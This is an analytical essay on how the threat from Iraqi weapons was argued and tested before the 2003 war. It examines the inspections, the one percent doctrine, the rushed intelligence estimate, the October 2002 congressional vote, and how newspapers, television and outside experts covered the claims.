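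In the summer of 1991 Iraq decided to destroy the weapons in secret, without inspectors watching, so it later had to prove what it had destroyed and how much. It gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons, and proposed chemical tests of the soil where it said it had poured away its anthrax. Blix's experts doubted that anyone could measure the amounts after so many years. Iraq also dug up a site where it said it had buried 157 bombs built to carry biological agents. Including those from an earlier dig, 128 had been accounted for when the inspectors left. Even a complete count would have shown only how many bombs Iraq had destroyed, and the inspectors also needed to know how many it had made.

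According to Gudrun Harrer, a historian of the nuclear inspections quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), in the first years Iraq admitted almost nothing that inspectors would not have discovered anyway, so few believed it when it tried to be more open between 1996 and 1998. Admitting to a machine the inspectors seemed to have forgotten would only have made them ask what else was missing. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led the nuclear programme, recalled, "One cover-up led to another, and another".

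Saddam also had trouble getting his officials to obey. He ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer. Other scholars think Saddam obstructed searches partly because the guards who had hidden the weapons also protected him, and he feared that inspectors would help his enemies find him. Obstruction is strong evidence of weapons only if a country without them would be much less likely to obstruct. If Iraq had other reasons for secrecy, analysts should have given its obstruction less weight.

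Iraq did not face an impossible demand. Blix noted that South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, won the world's confidence through two years of wholehearted cooperation with the IAEA. Iraq could have done the same in 1991. By 2003 it had wasted most of its credibility, and it began to take more initiative only at the end of January, about seven weeks before the invasion.

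### The mushroom cloud and the one percent doctrine

Officials had one argument that did not depend on what the inspectors found. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice said there would always be some uncertainty about how soon Saddam could get a nuclear weapon, but "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". The journalist Ron Suskind reported a more general version in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). By his account, Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind presents the remark as a guide to the administration's later policy, including on Iraq.

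Applied to Iraq, the argument has five steps:

1. A nuclear explosion in an American city would be a catastrophe.
2. Iraq might build a bomb and use it, or give it to terrorists.
3. Nobody can be certain of this until it happens.
4. When the harm is so great, a small chance calls for the same response as a certainty.
5. An invasion would remove the danger at a lower cost.

Nobody disputed that a nuclear explosion would be a catastrophe, and few would have called an Iraqi bomb impossible. Complete certainty might also have come too late. But governments rarely have complete certainty about anything, and the IAEA had given them a good deal of evidence about Iraq's nuclear work. A bomb programme needs years of visible industrial work before it produces a weapon, so inspectors with cameras and air samplers had a good chance of detecting one early.

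The argument fails mainly at the fourth step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would kill 500,000 people and a war to prevent it would kill 20,000. If the chance of the attack is 1 percent, doing nothing would lose 5,000 lives on average, and the war does more harm than good. If the chance is 10 percent, doing nothing would lose 50,000 on average, and the war may be worth fighting. The two losses are equal at 4 percent. Someone who treats every small chance as a certainty compares 500,000 deaths with 20,000 each time and always chooses war. Small chances of enormous harm do deserve attention, and a 1 percent chance would have justified spending a great deal on inspectors, but a government still has to estimate the chance.

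The political theorist Corey Robin's *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War* (2013) shows that this way of thinking is old. Cardinal Richelieu wrote that in affairs of state "urgent conjecture must sometimes take the place of proof". The American judge Learned Hand proposed weighing the gravity of an evil "discounted by its improbability", which is close to the calculation above, except that the one percent doctrine does not discount for improbability. Robin also quotes Richard Perle, a Pentagon adviser, who said of Saddam's nuclear progress, "It's always further than we think", which implies that every estimate is too low.

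Robin argues that such reasoning moves the burden of proof to the sceptic, and that officials were often "disarmingly honest" about using it. An exchange after the invasion supports him. When the journalist Diane Sawyer asked Bush about the difference between having weapons and possibly acquiring them, he answered, "So what's the difference?" But in 2002 officials had told the public that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons, not that they were acting on a small chance.

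The last step in the argument, that war would remove the danger at little cost, needed as much scrutiny as the claims about weapons. In his March interview, Cheney said that war would have costs, but lower ones than if it came one, two or three years later, and that Iraqis would greet Americans as liberators. He did not apply the worst-case standard to his own plan, even though the CIA had warned that Saddam would be less restrained once he thought he could not prevent an attack. There was surely more than a one percent chance that an invasion would provoke a chemical or biological attack, or that weapons would go missing in the confusion. If a one percent risk must be treated as a certainty, so must those outcomes, and the rule then gives as strong a reason against the war as for it.

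Many dangers besides Iraq also reached the one percent threshold. Kaufmann notes that dozens of countries had chemical or biological weapons or could develop them quickly, and that several had helped terrorists more than Iraq had. About two kilograms of weapons-grade uranium had disappeared from a research centre in Georgia in 1993. This was less than a fifth of the amount needed for a bomb, but it was already outside any government's control. The United States could not go to war over every such risk, so it had to rank them by likelihood and by what it could do about them.

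Officials did this with North Korea, which announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five days later, Rumsfeld said that finding nothing might count against Iraq, and he also praised Bush's determination to "follow a diplomatic path" with North Korea, according to the Washington File's *Rumsfeld Says Iraq Must Prove It Has No Outlawed Weapons* (2003).

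## Congress and the vote of October 2002

Congress authorised the war on 10 and 11 October 2002, almost seven weeks before inspectors returned to Iraq. Members therefore had to judge the claims about Iraqi weapons mainly from what the intelligence agencies and the White House told them. According to the marketplace theory, the opposition party should have tested those claims. The Democrats were well placed to do so because they controlled the Senate and chaired its committees, including the one that oversees the CIA.

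### Three weeks to write an estimate

On 8 September Vice President Cheney said on television that the administration wanted a vote before Congress adjourned in October. One senator protested in a speech in the Congressional Record that this left only weeks for a decision that would probably mean a land invasion. Midterm elections were due on 5 November, less than four weeks after the vote.

The agencies had never produced a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* describes letters from four Democratic senators requesting one. Richard Durbin wrote on 9 September and also asked for a public summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, wrote the next day to ask about the weapons, Iraq's readiness to fight, how an American attack would affect neighbouring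 countries, and how Saddam would respond to it. Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin followed within a week. When the Republican Richard Lugar remarked at a closed hearing that Bush had not had the benefit of an estimate either, CIA director Tenet replied that he saw the president every morning, six days a week.

Graham later said Tenet had resisted the request and agreed only to an estimate on weapons. The agencies finished it in three weeks, although estimates normally take months. Most of the analysts involved told the committee that more time would not have changed their main conclusions, and the committee agreed that haste had not caused the serious errors.

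Haste did affect the summary at the front. A State Department analyst said the agencies had failed to make the key judgements reflect "what was in the back of the book", which worried him because many readers read only that summary. It stated flatly that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons, although a CIA biological weapons analyst said that "we assess" would have been more accurate. A senator who read only the summary therefore got a more confident account than one who read everything.

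### How many members read it

The estimate was 92 pages long and reached Congress about ten days before the vote. Any member could read it, but only in a secure room. There are two counts of how many members read it.

In 2004 the *Washington Post*, citing congressional aides who guarded the classified copies, reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. Three years later, The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* described a survey of the senators who had voted. Twenty-two said they had read the whole document, and 38 said they had not or could not remember. The other 36 declined to comment or never replied.

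Neither count is very reliable. The *Post* reportedly relied on logs that senators had to sign, but the Intelligence Committee told The Hill that no record existed of who had read the estimate. The survey relied on senators' memories of whether they had read it, and by then it was embarrassing not to have done so. Brooks Jackson, in FactCheck.org's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspected for this reason that 22 was too high.

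Six is probably too low a count of the senators who read the estimate. On the Intelligence Committee alone, eight of the nine Democrats recalled reading it. Some of them may have read it at the committee's closed meetings, where the aides guarding the other copies would not have seen them. A former intelligence staffer said with "100 percent certainty" that the total was fewer than ten. The true number is probably between eight and 22, out of 100 senators. For the House, the only figure is the *Post*'s "handful".

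Many who skipped the document thought they already knew what was in it. John Kerry said he had read the summary and got the rest "straight" from senior officials in personal briefings. Others relied on staff memos, or on secret briefings by Powell, Rumsfeld and Tenet. The briefers included the officials whose claims the senators were supposed to be checking.

### What Graham knew and could not say

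Graham read the estimate and voted against the war. In the Frontline interview *Sen. Bob Graham*, he recalled asking Tenet why the CIA had rejected the Energy Department's judgement on the aluminium tubes, and finding the answer "very unsatisfactory". Senators also asked whether any American in Iraq had checked the 550 sites where weapons were supposed to be, and Tenet said nobody had.

Graham had asked the CIA to publish the estimate with only the secrets removed. When the public paper left out most of the doubts, he was angry that senators who had seen a "significantly different assessment" could not mention it. He told colleagues to read the classified estimate, but on the Senate floor he could only warn that those who gave Bush the authority would have "blood on their hands", without citing the evidence that had convinced him.

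Graham's memory is not perfect. In the interview, he has Tenet attributing the information on the sites to "reliable sources", but in a 2007 St. Petersburg Times article, *Rushing Past Warning Signs*, Tenet names Iraqi exiles. Graham also wrote that every agency agreed Saddam would use such weapons only if attacked first, but the estimate was less definite. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) lists sentences missing from the public version. In one, the agencies had "low confidence" in their ability to say when Saddam would use the weapons. In another, they allowed that he might strike the United States "possibly for revenge".

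The judgement about Saddam's intentions also became public before the vote, when newspapers reported Tenet's letter of 7 October to Graham. NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite* reports that the letter included the view that arming terrorists against the United States would be an "extreme step" for Saddam, a last chance for vengeance. Secrecy can explain why members did not argue in public about who had dissented on the tubes, but not why so few of them argued that Saddam was unlikely to attack, since by then they could quote the CIA.

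Kaufmann found that more than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October, and that none questioned the nuclear claim or the account of Saddam's intentions. He lists hearings held by the foreign affairs, armed services and government reform committees, but not those of the intelligence committees, where, by Graham's account, senators pressed Tenet hard. Kaufmann's finding therefore reflects what members were willing or able to say in open debate, and some had more doubts than it suggests.

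### The vote

The House voted on 10 October, and the Senate in the early hours of the 11th. The official roll calls divide as follows:

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| House Republicans | 215 | 6 |
| House Democrats | 81 | 126 |
| House independent | 0 | 1 |
| **House total** | **296** | **133** |
| Senate Republicans | 48 | 1 |
| Senate Democrats | 29 | 21 |
| Senate independent | 0 | 1 |
| **Senate total** | **77** | **23** |

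Democrats could have stopped the resolution in the Senate, where it would have failed by 48 votes to 52 if all 50 of them had voted no. In the House, the 215 Republicans who voted yes were a bare majority of the 429 members voting, so Democrats could not have stopped it there.

Reading the estimate may have made some difference. Of the eight Intelligence Committee Democrats who said they had read it, five voted against the war (63 percent), compared with 16 of the other 42 Democratic senators (38 percent). The numbers are small, and senators who already had doubts had more reason to read it. All eight Republicans on the committee voted for the war, including Pat Roberts, who said the estimate had convinced him that Saddam had the weapons. Jackson thinks it is far from clear that more senators would have had doubts if more had read the estimate, since most of the agencies agreed with its main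 conclusions.

### Why the Democrats did not stop it

Kaufmann argues that reframing the issue split the Democrats, so those who still trusted containment could not unite the party against the war. He adds that Democrats with presidential ambitions preferred to criticise Bush for not being tough enough. He expects strong opposition only after a policy has failed and done great harm, as when Congress turned against the Vietnam War in 1973.

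The political scientist Ronald Krebs thought this gave too little weight to September 11. Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), in *Selling the Market Short?*, an exchange of letters in the journal that had published Kaufmann's study, offered competing explanations. Krebs's letter, which Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005) quotes at length, argues that most Democrats kept quiet because they had no reply that the public would accept, and not mainly because Bush had persuaded them. He calls this "rhetorical coercion", and goes through the objections that Democrats might have raised:

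| Possible objection | Why Krebs thinks it could not win |
|---|---|
| Saddam is a minor figure | Both parties had treated him as a serious threat for years |
| He can be deterred | The alleged link to al-Qaeda and Pollack's arguments had undercut this |
| He is probably not building these weapons | After September 11, the possibility that he was counted for more than the probability that he was not |
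| Al-Qaeda and loose nuclear material in the former Soviet Union should come first | Officials forecast an easy war, so the country could apparently do everything at once |

Krebs explains the public's reaction through psychology. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and strong emotion makes them think more about what could happen than about how probable it is. He says the administration's success had little to do with the presidential system, whereas Kaufmann's study had put much of the blame on the president's authority and control of intelligence. If Kaufmann is right, a president can inflate a threat in fairly ordinary times, but on Krebs's account it takes something like September 11.

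Krebs developed the argument with Jennifer Lobasz in *Fixing the Meaning of 9/11* (2007). An attack can be understood in several ways, such as a crime or the start of a war. Krebs and Lobasz argue that once Americans had come to see the September 11 attacks as part of a war on terror against evil enemies, Democrats had no acceptable way to object to fighting Saddam Hussein, whom both parties had long called evil. In their account, this interpretation of the attacks constrained Democrats more than the fear the attacks caused.

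Daniel Nexon, who wrote the blog post that quotes Krebs and went to graduate school with him, thinks Krebs is largely right. But he sees a danger of circular reasoning, in which the opposition's failure is taken as proof that it could not have succeeded. Better organised opponents might have found an argument that scholars have not thought of. He also asks why Krebs uses psychology to explain the public but a lack of good arguments to explain politicians, who may have been just as frightened.

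In *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), Jane Kellett Cramer, who co-edited the volume on threat inflation with Thrall, argues that pressure to be patriotic silenced the opposition in early 2002 and defeated it in the fight over the resolution. She rejects the two main explanations for the case, executive power and public fear. In her account, the pressure came from two norms, one that discourages debate on national security and another that makes Congress defer to the president on decisions about war. She traces both norms to a militarised political culture that became established during the Cold War, and considers them anti-democratic, unlike ordinary patriotism.

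The accounts overlap more than their authors suggest. A norm of deferring to the president is hard to distinguish from what Kaufmann calls the president's authority in foreign policy, and an argument may be "unacceptable" in Krebs's sense because it sounds unpatriotic. The accounts differ mostly over whether the Democrats who voted for war believed in the threat and whether the vote would have gone the same way without September 11.

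### Evidence that could settle it

In Congress, 147 Democrats voted no, which counts against any claim that the opposition was simply silenced. Krebs writes that most Democrats who might otherwise have opposed the administration "jumped on the bandwagon". This cannot be true of the House. Even if all 207 Democrats who voted there would otherwise have opposed the war, only 81 of them, fewer than half, voted yes. It could be true of the Senate, where 29 of 50 Democrats voted yes.

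Kaufmann's split describes the result better, but a vote does not reveal a motive. A party can split because only some of its members are convinced or because some face more political risk than others. There are signs that political risk may have influenced the vote. Democrats held 14 of the Senate seats up for election that November, and ten of those 14 senators voted for the war, compared with 19 of the other 36 Democrats. Kerry, John Edwards, Joseph Biden, Hillary Clinton and Christopher Dodd all voted yes and later ran for president, but so did Graham, who voted no. If the 14 had voted yes at the same rate as the other Democrats, only two or three fewer of them would have supported the war, and several of the 14 came from conservative states. All three accounts also predict that ambitious politicians would be careful.

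The Senate's vote in January 1991 on the first war against Iraq is a better test of Cramer's account. The Senate authorised that war by only 52 votes to 47, with 45 Democrats against. The Cold War culture that Cramer describes was already decades old, yet those Democrats opposed a president who had half a million troops in the region. September 11 is the obvious candidate for what had changed by 2002, which favours Krebs. But the 1991 war had also ended in a quick victory that embarrassed its opponents, and the 1991 vote came two months after an election instead of just before one. Cramer could reasonably reply that the norms were the same in 2002 but the penalty for breaking them had grown.

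Letters, diaries and notes of party meetings from the autumn of 2002 would be the most useful evidence of why Democrats voted yes. If they were privately afraid of an Iraqi attack, that would support Kaufmann's account. If they doubted the threat but feared having their patriotism questioned, that would support Cramer's. If they tried out objections and dropped them because voters would not listen, that would support Krebs's. Some of the support was clearly sincere. *The Vital Center Reborn* (2021) describes liberal intellectuals who, after September 11, wanted their side to confront dictatorships and promote democracy as part of a renewal of liberalism. They had their own reasons for wanting a confrontation, so nobody had to silence them.

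## The press and the outside experts

Reporters usually need someone to quote before they can write that a president may be wrong. On Iraq, leading Democrats gave them little to quote, and most of the people who understood the weapons worked for the government. Some reporters found those people anyway. In the autumn of 2002, two newsrooms investigated the aluminium tubes and reported different things, largely because they had spoken to different people.

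### Two newsrooms and the same tubes

Judith Miller and Michael Gordon wrote the *New York Times* article of 8 September 2002 that made the tubes famous. Michael Massing wrote in *The New York Review of Books* in February 2004 that Gordon knew how Iraq's progress towards a bomb had shocked American analysts after the 1991 war, and that Miller had interviewed several defectors, one of them through Ahmed Chalabi, the leader of the Iraqi National Congress. They got the story of the tubes from administration officials, and closed the article with a defector's claims about chemical weapons.

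That morning Vice President Cheney cited the article on television. In a clip that PBS's *The New York Times WMD Coverage* replayed, he said he did not want to discuss intelligence sources, but the purchases were "now public" and he wanted to attribute the news to the *Times*. Viewers could easily have taken this for independent confirmation, although the newspaper had got its information from Cheney's own colleagues. Gordon denies that the story was a leak. He told Massing that somebody mentioned the tubes to him and that checking took a lot of work.

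David Albright, a physicist and former inspector who ran a small think tank called the Institute for Science and International Security, tried to correct the story. He himself believed that Saddam had WMD, and he wanted strict measures to contain him. In several long conversations he told Miller that many centrifuge experts doubted the official account. Miller and Gordon's next article, on 13 September, mentioned a debate in its sixth paragraph and quoted a senior official who called it "a footnote, not a split". Albright had spoken to many of the experts concerned and thought the newspaper had chosen to "ice out the critics".

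The Washington bureau of Knight Ridder, a company with 31 newspapers, went to different sources. Its chief, John Walcott, had been hearing since late summer from career officers, analysts and diplomats who thought the administration was misusing intelligence. He assigned two reporters, Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel, to talk to them. When the CIA published its unclassified paper in October, Landay noticed a brief admission that some specialists disagreed about the tubes. He kept making calls until he reached a veteran of the American enrichment programme who had seen the data and did not find it conclusive. On 8 October, two days before the House voted, the three men reported that a growing number of people inside the government believed officials had exaggerated the threat.

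Walcott attributed the difference to the rank of reporters' sources. Political appointees had "closed ranks", so a reporter who spoke only to assistant secretaries and their superiors would not have heard the doubts. The working analysts had handled the evidence themselves and had no policy to promote.

Knight Ridder's reporters made mistakes too. In September Landay repeated the claim that Iraq was "aggressively trying to rebuild" its weapons programmes as if it were well known. One expert he quoted objected that the tubes were too narrow and their metal too hard for centrifuges, which was a weaker argument than that their walls were too thick. But the bureau's main finding, that specialists disagreed, would have been true even if Iraq had wanted the tubes for centrifuges.

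Gordon argues in his defence that most of the intelligence agencies believed the centrifuge theory, and he is right. Miller told Massing that a reporter's job was to tell readers "what the government thought about Iraq's arsenal", not to assess the government's information. The articles fell short even by that standard, because the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists were also part of the government.

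Few people in power read Knight Ridder's version, since the company owned no newspaper in Washington or New York. Other papers began covering the disputes in mid-October, and the *Times* ran two front-page articles about them that month. Massing found relatively few articles about the disputes between November and January, mostly on inside pages.

### What the editors admitted

On 26 May 2004 the editors of the *Times* published a note about their own coverage. They had found articles that were "not as rigorous" as they should have been, and wished they had re-examined the claims more aggressively as new evidence emerged or failed to emerge. Younge's *New York Times admits failures in run up to war* reports that the editors conceded the tubes story needed more caution. Tom Rosenstiel, who directed a research group on journalism, told PBS that the note described a closed circle, in which reporters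 checked a source's claims with officials friendly to that source.

The editors named no reporters and blamed colleagues who had been "too intent on rushing scoops into the paper". Miller had written or co-written four of the six main articles they criticised. Massing pointed out in a second article for The New York Review of Books that their note appeared at the bottom of page A10. The *Times* had used the same page in January 2003 for its main report on the nuclear inspectors' preliminary findings, including those on the tubes. Daniel Okrent, the newspaper's public editor, was blunter than the note. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Okrent Lays Down a Challenge* (2004), he wrote that anyone who read the paper between September 2002 and June 2003 would have got the "unmistakable" impression that Saddam had or was acquiring a frightening arsenal.

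The *Washington Post* put its self-examination on the front page that August. Kurtz (2004), in *The Post on WMDs*, reported that between August 2002 and the invasion the paper had run more than 140 front-page stories that focused heavily on the administration's rhetoric against Iraq. It had also run a good deal of sceptical reporting, usually much further back:

| Date | Subject | Page |
|---|---|---|
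| 10 September 2002 | CIA has no convincing evidence of a link between Saddam and al-Qaeda | A1 |
| 19 September 2002 | Independent experts question the claim about the tubes | A18 |
| 12 December 2002 | Officials suspect that al-Qaeda got nerve agent from Iraqis | A1 |
| January 2003 | Second article questioning the tubes | A1 |
| 30 January 2003 | Evidence that Iraq is hiding weapons material is "still circumstantial" | A14 |
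| 6 February 2003 | Doubts about the germ trucks in Powell's speech | A28 |
| 16 March 2003 | Agencies cannot say what weapons Iraq has or where they are | A17 |
| 18 March 2003 | Others have challenged or disproved several official claims | A13 |

The editors gave several reasons. Stories about the coming war crowded out the others, and Walter Pincus, who wrote many of the sceptical ones, was hard to edit. Leonard Downie, the executive editor, also said that dissenters' inability to give their names had influenced some of his decisions. Serving officers could not speak openly, and when the reporter Thomas Ricks wrote an article in October 2002 on military officers' worries about an invasion, an editor killed it partly because so many of the people it named had retired.

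The *Post* was less strict about alarming news. Two unnamed officials supplied its nerve agent story of 12 December, and the story's author, Barton Gellman, later said they were wrong. This is the double standard that Kaufmann lists among his signs of threat inflation, though probably nobody at the paper intended it.

Downie said of Powell's speech that the *Post* could not "marshal enough evidence to say he was wrong". Bob Woodward, who helped get Pincus's March article published, had sources who called the evidence thin, but none who said that Iraq had no weapons. He also admitted that journalists risked looking silly if troops then found weapons. Both men were asking whether reporters could prove the officials wrong. Reporting that officials had not proved their case required much less evidence, and by March the *Post* had enough to do so.

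Downie rejected the idea that different coverage would have prevented the war, though nobody can test whether he was right. The *Post* review established that the newspaper knew of the doubts and that its editors' decisions affected how many readers would notice them.

### Counting the voices on television

Most Americans got their news from television and radio, so the newspapers' choices reached them mainly through broadcasters. *In Iraq Crisis, Networks Are Megaphones for Official Views* (2003), by FAIR, a media watchdog that also campaigns, covered everyone who appeared on camera in stories about Iraq on the evening programmes of ABC, CBS, NBC and PBS from 30 January to 12 February 2003. It counted 393 people, 76 percent of them current or former officials.

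Kaufmann reports that only 17 percent of the sources in the count were sceptical of the administration's policy, and most of those were officials from Iraq or other foreign countries. Sceptical Americans made up 4 percent of the sources, or about 16 people, and half of them belonged to no expert or advocacy group. That leaves about eight informed American critics on four programmes in two weeks. Those two weeks included Powell's speech to the Security Council, so officials probably took up more of the news than usual.

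Two political scientists, Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino, covered a much longer period, examining all 908 stories about Iraq on ABC and CBS from 1 August 2002 to the start of the war, as summarised in Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008). Of the statements they counted, 34 percent supported the administration, 35 percent were neutral and 30 percent were opposed. But nearly all the support came from the administration and nearly all the opposition from foreigners, according to CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI*. Democrats and anti-war groups were "barely audible". *Whose Views Made the News?* (2010), the published version of the study, added NBC.

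The two counts differ on how much criticism was aired, partly because FAIR counted people and Hayes and Guardino counted statements, but both show few American critics.

### False beliefs and the choice of channel

A third study looked at the audience. Kull, Ramsay and colleagues (2003), in *Misperceptions, the Media and the Iraq War*, polled 3,334 Americans between June and September 2003, and asked 1,362 of them about three beliefs. These were that the United States had found clear evidence that Saddam worked closely with al-Qaeda, that it had found WMD in Iraq, and that most people in the world favoured the war. All three were false, and 60 percent of those asked held at least one. The share varied greatly with people's main source of news:

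| Main source of news | Held at least one false belief |
|---|---|
| Fox | 80% |
| CBS | 71% |
| ABC | 61% |
| NBC | 55% |
| CNN | 55% |
| Newspapers and magazines | 47% |
| NPR or PBS (public broadcasters) | 23% |

Support for the war rose with the number of false beliefs people held, from 23 percent among those who held none of the three to 86 percent among those who held all three.

Fox did not necessarily mislead its viewers, because viewers choose their channel. Someone who admired President Bush might have picked Fox for that reason and believed the same things without watching it. Kull and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing people with similar politics. Among those who planned to vote for Bush, 78 percent of Fox viewers believed in the al-Qaeda evidence, against 50 percent of the NPR and PBS audience. Among those who planned to vote for a Democrat, the figures were 48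 percent and zero.

These comparisons are useful but inconclusive. Only 3 percent of respondents, about 100 people, relied mainly on NPR or PBS, so the figures for Bush supporters among them are based on very few answers. Bush voters can also differ in ways the pollsters did not measure, and the more hawkish ones may prefer Fox. Kaufmann thought self-selection might explain the whole pattern.

CBS viewers were more Democratic than average but still had the second-highest rate of false beliefs, so party loyalty alone cannot explain their beliefs. They were also the most likely to say that Iraq had been directly involved in the September 11 attacks, at 33 percent against 24 percent for Fox viewers. They had less education than average, but they were more likely than average to give that answer at every level of education and in every party group.

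Following the news more closely did not reliably reduce false beliefs. Among Bush's supporters, the average rate of false belief rose from 40 percent of those who ignored news about Iraq to 54 percent of those who followed it very closely. Among supporters of a Democrat, it fell from 22 to 11 percent. People seem to have taken from the news what suited their loyalties, or else the most loyal followed it most closely. A study would have to track the same people over time to distinguish between these explanations. The pollsters asked their questions after the invasion, so the results also provide little evidence of how the coverage of 2002 had built support for it.

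### How a quiet opposition makes a quiet press

Hayes and Guardino's count suggests a habit that political scientists call indexing, in which reporters match the range of views in the news to the range among officials with the power to affect the outcome. The news reflects a policy fight between the two parties, but when they agree, or one keeps quiet, critics outside government get little space, however good their arguments are.

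Reporters have sensible reasons to focus on disagreements among officials. Those disagreements are news because officials decide what will happen, and a reporter who quotes both parties is hard to accuse of bias. This focus also saves reporters work, because politicians who oppose a policy hold hearings, make speeches and release documents that reporters can use. Massing writes that Democrats' reluctance to criticise Bush left reporters without opposition voices to quote or hearings to cover.

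Indexing makes the press depend on the opposition, whereas the marketplace theory treats them as separate checks, one of which can work when the other fails. When the opposition is silent, reporters carry less criticism, voters hear fewer reasons for doubt, and politicians see less to gain from speaking up. The Democrats' difficulties in October 2002 therefore weakened two of the three checking institutions.

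Indexing does not fit the Iraq coverage perfectly. Many Democrats in Congress voted against the war, so under the theory their objections should have received more coverage than they did. Perhaps reporters discounted them because the resolution was sure to pass and the party's best-known figures supported it. The theory in its simple form also leaves out foreigners, who supplied most of the criticism on television. Hayes and Guardino argue in *Influence from Abroad* that these critics turned many Democrats and independents against the war even while American leaders supported it. A related article of theirs used more than 1,400 news stories and nine surveys of over 5,700 people, according to Ithaca College Intercom. Foreign opposition could thus partly replace domestic opposition, but more Americans said they would trust the administration than international inspectors, by 52 to 36 percent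 in a December 2002 poll.

The administration also rewarded friendly reporters with interviews and seats on official flights, and excluded others. The *Post*'s Dana Priest said that sceptical articles brought hate mail questioning the reporters' patriotism.

Some of this deference predated September 11. The sociologist Steven Clayman and colleagues studied more than 4,600 questions reporters asked presidents at press conferences between 1953 and 2000. Reporters were twice as likely to be "cautious and deferential" about foreign and military affairs as about domestic ones, in both war and peace, according to Duck of Minerva's *Patriot games* (2008). The researchers suggested that reporters had less independent information on foreign affairs, or that patriotism restrained them. Either way, the finding supports Kaufmann's view that much of the failure came from lasting features of American politics.

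### The experts who objected

Independent experts were the remaining check, and many of them objected. On 26 September 2002, 33 scholars of international relations paid for an advertisement in the *New York Times* arguing that war with Iraq was not in America's national interest. They wrote that nobody had produced credible evidence of cooperation between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and that Saddam could not use a nuclear weapon without suffering massive retaliation. Mearsheimer, Walt and Kaufmann all signed it, so Kaufmann had taken part in the debate he later studied.

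The centrifuge specialists made a narrower objection. When the *Times* did not report their doubts as Albright had hoped, he wrote his own study of the tubes and took it to Joby Warrick, a *Post* reporter who normally covered the environment. The resulting article ran on page A18 on 19 September. Albright also appeared often on television that autumn, where he felt pressure "to stick to the subject, which was Iraq's bad behavior". After he said on one cable programme that inspections should continue, the host told him off during the break.

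Kaufmann gives three reasons why outside critics had so little influence. The first is the authority of the White House, which no rival can match on national security. Critics had to answer its claims one by one and seldom got to present a full account of their own. When reporters quoted a critic, they gave the official claim at least as much respect. Officials could also repeat a discredited claim and still persuade some people.

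Another reason was that the experts were divided. Academics rarely speak with one voice, and few offered a comprehensive critique. Pollack's book gave readers who distrusted Bush an expert who favored invasion. Conservative think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute could also answer any expert with another of apparently equal standing, and most people cannot judge which is better qualified or more disinterested.

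A later episode tests the point about division. In October 2004 Patrick Jackson and Stuart Kaufman (a different scholar from Chaim Kaufmann) organised an open letter in which specialists called for a fundamental reassessment of the Iraq war. *Security Scholars for a Sensible Foreign Policy* (Jackson and Kaufman 2007) describes the effort as an attempt to intervene in politics while keeping a scholar's detachment. *Scholarly activism* (Farrell 2007) quotes Jackson and Kaufman's verdict that the letter had "remarkable success" in building agreement among scholars but was a "miserable failure" in the public debate.

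If division had been the main obstacle, this much agreement should have had some effect. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who had signed the letter, thought detachment could not work because Americans now treated professors as partisans whatever they said. He wanted scholars to openly attack people who passed off propaganda as research. That might win an argument, but it would also confirm the suspicion that scholars take sides.

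The letter is an imperfect test, however. C. L. Ball, commenting on Farrell's article, objected that the letter appeared weeks before a presidential election, that it was rather mild by then, and that some signatories were not security experts. Ball thought the same letter "would have helped" in October 2002. The advertisement of September 2002 is evidence against this. People in the relevant field published it early enough to influence the vote, but Congress authorised the war two weeks later.

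### When to defer, and to whom

Most readers could not have settled any of these questions themselves, so they had to rely on others. Those who believed the first tubes story trusted the *Times*, which trusted senior officials, who trusted the CIA, which relied largely on one specialist. At each stage, people could reasonably assume that someone else had checked. However many respectable sources repeat a claim, its reliability depends on how well someone able to judge it has examined it.

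It helps to ask who had both the skill to judge a particular claim and a chance to see the evidence, because the answer differed from one claim to the next:

| Claim | People with skill and access | What the public could learn from them before the war |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes were for centrifuges | Energy Department specialists and the IAEA | The specialists disagreed; inspectors found that the tubes fitted rockets |
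| Iraq made germs in trucks | Curveball's German interviewers and a few CIA officers | Nothing |
| Saddam would attack America | CIA analysts, and scholars of deterrence for the general argument | An unprovoked attack was unlikely |

The scholars who signed the advertisement were authorities on deterrence, but they knew no more about centrifuges than other well-read people. Albright was an expert on centrifuges but not on deterrence. How much risk to accept is not a technical question, so neither he nor the scholars could answer it for voters.

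Experts' titles were a poor guide to what they knew. Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom Miller and many television producers consulted, had been a senior figure in Iraq's nuclear programme, but he had resigned in 1990 and had no first-hand knowledge of anything later. Albright's institute had employed him and parted with him in 1999 because his claims had become so inflated. David Kay, whom reporters often quoted arguing against inspections, had spent no more than five weeks as an inspector in Iraq, all in 1991, according to the IAEA. The agency had an interest in belittling a critic, but reporters could have checked the dates.

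People who argue against their own side deserve some extra credit. Albright, for example, disputed evidence for a danger he believed in. But that credit can be misplaced, since Pollack's change of mind made him more persuasive even though he was wrong.

In September 2002 a careful reader of the *Post* had good reason to stay undecided about the tubes, because the CIA had seen evidence that outsiders had not, but some specialists disagreed with the agency. By late January the inspectors had reported on the tubes, and it made sense to defer to them. There was no such group to defer to on biological weapons. Pincus recalled that even Blix had expected to find WMD at first, so a reader could make the same mistake without being gullible.

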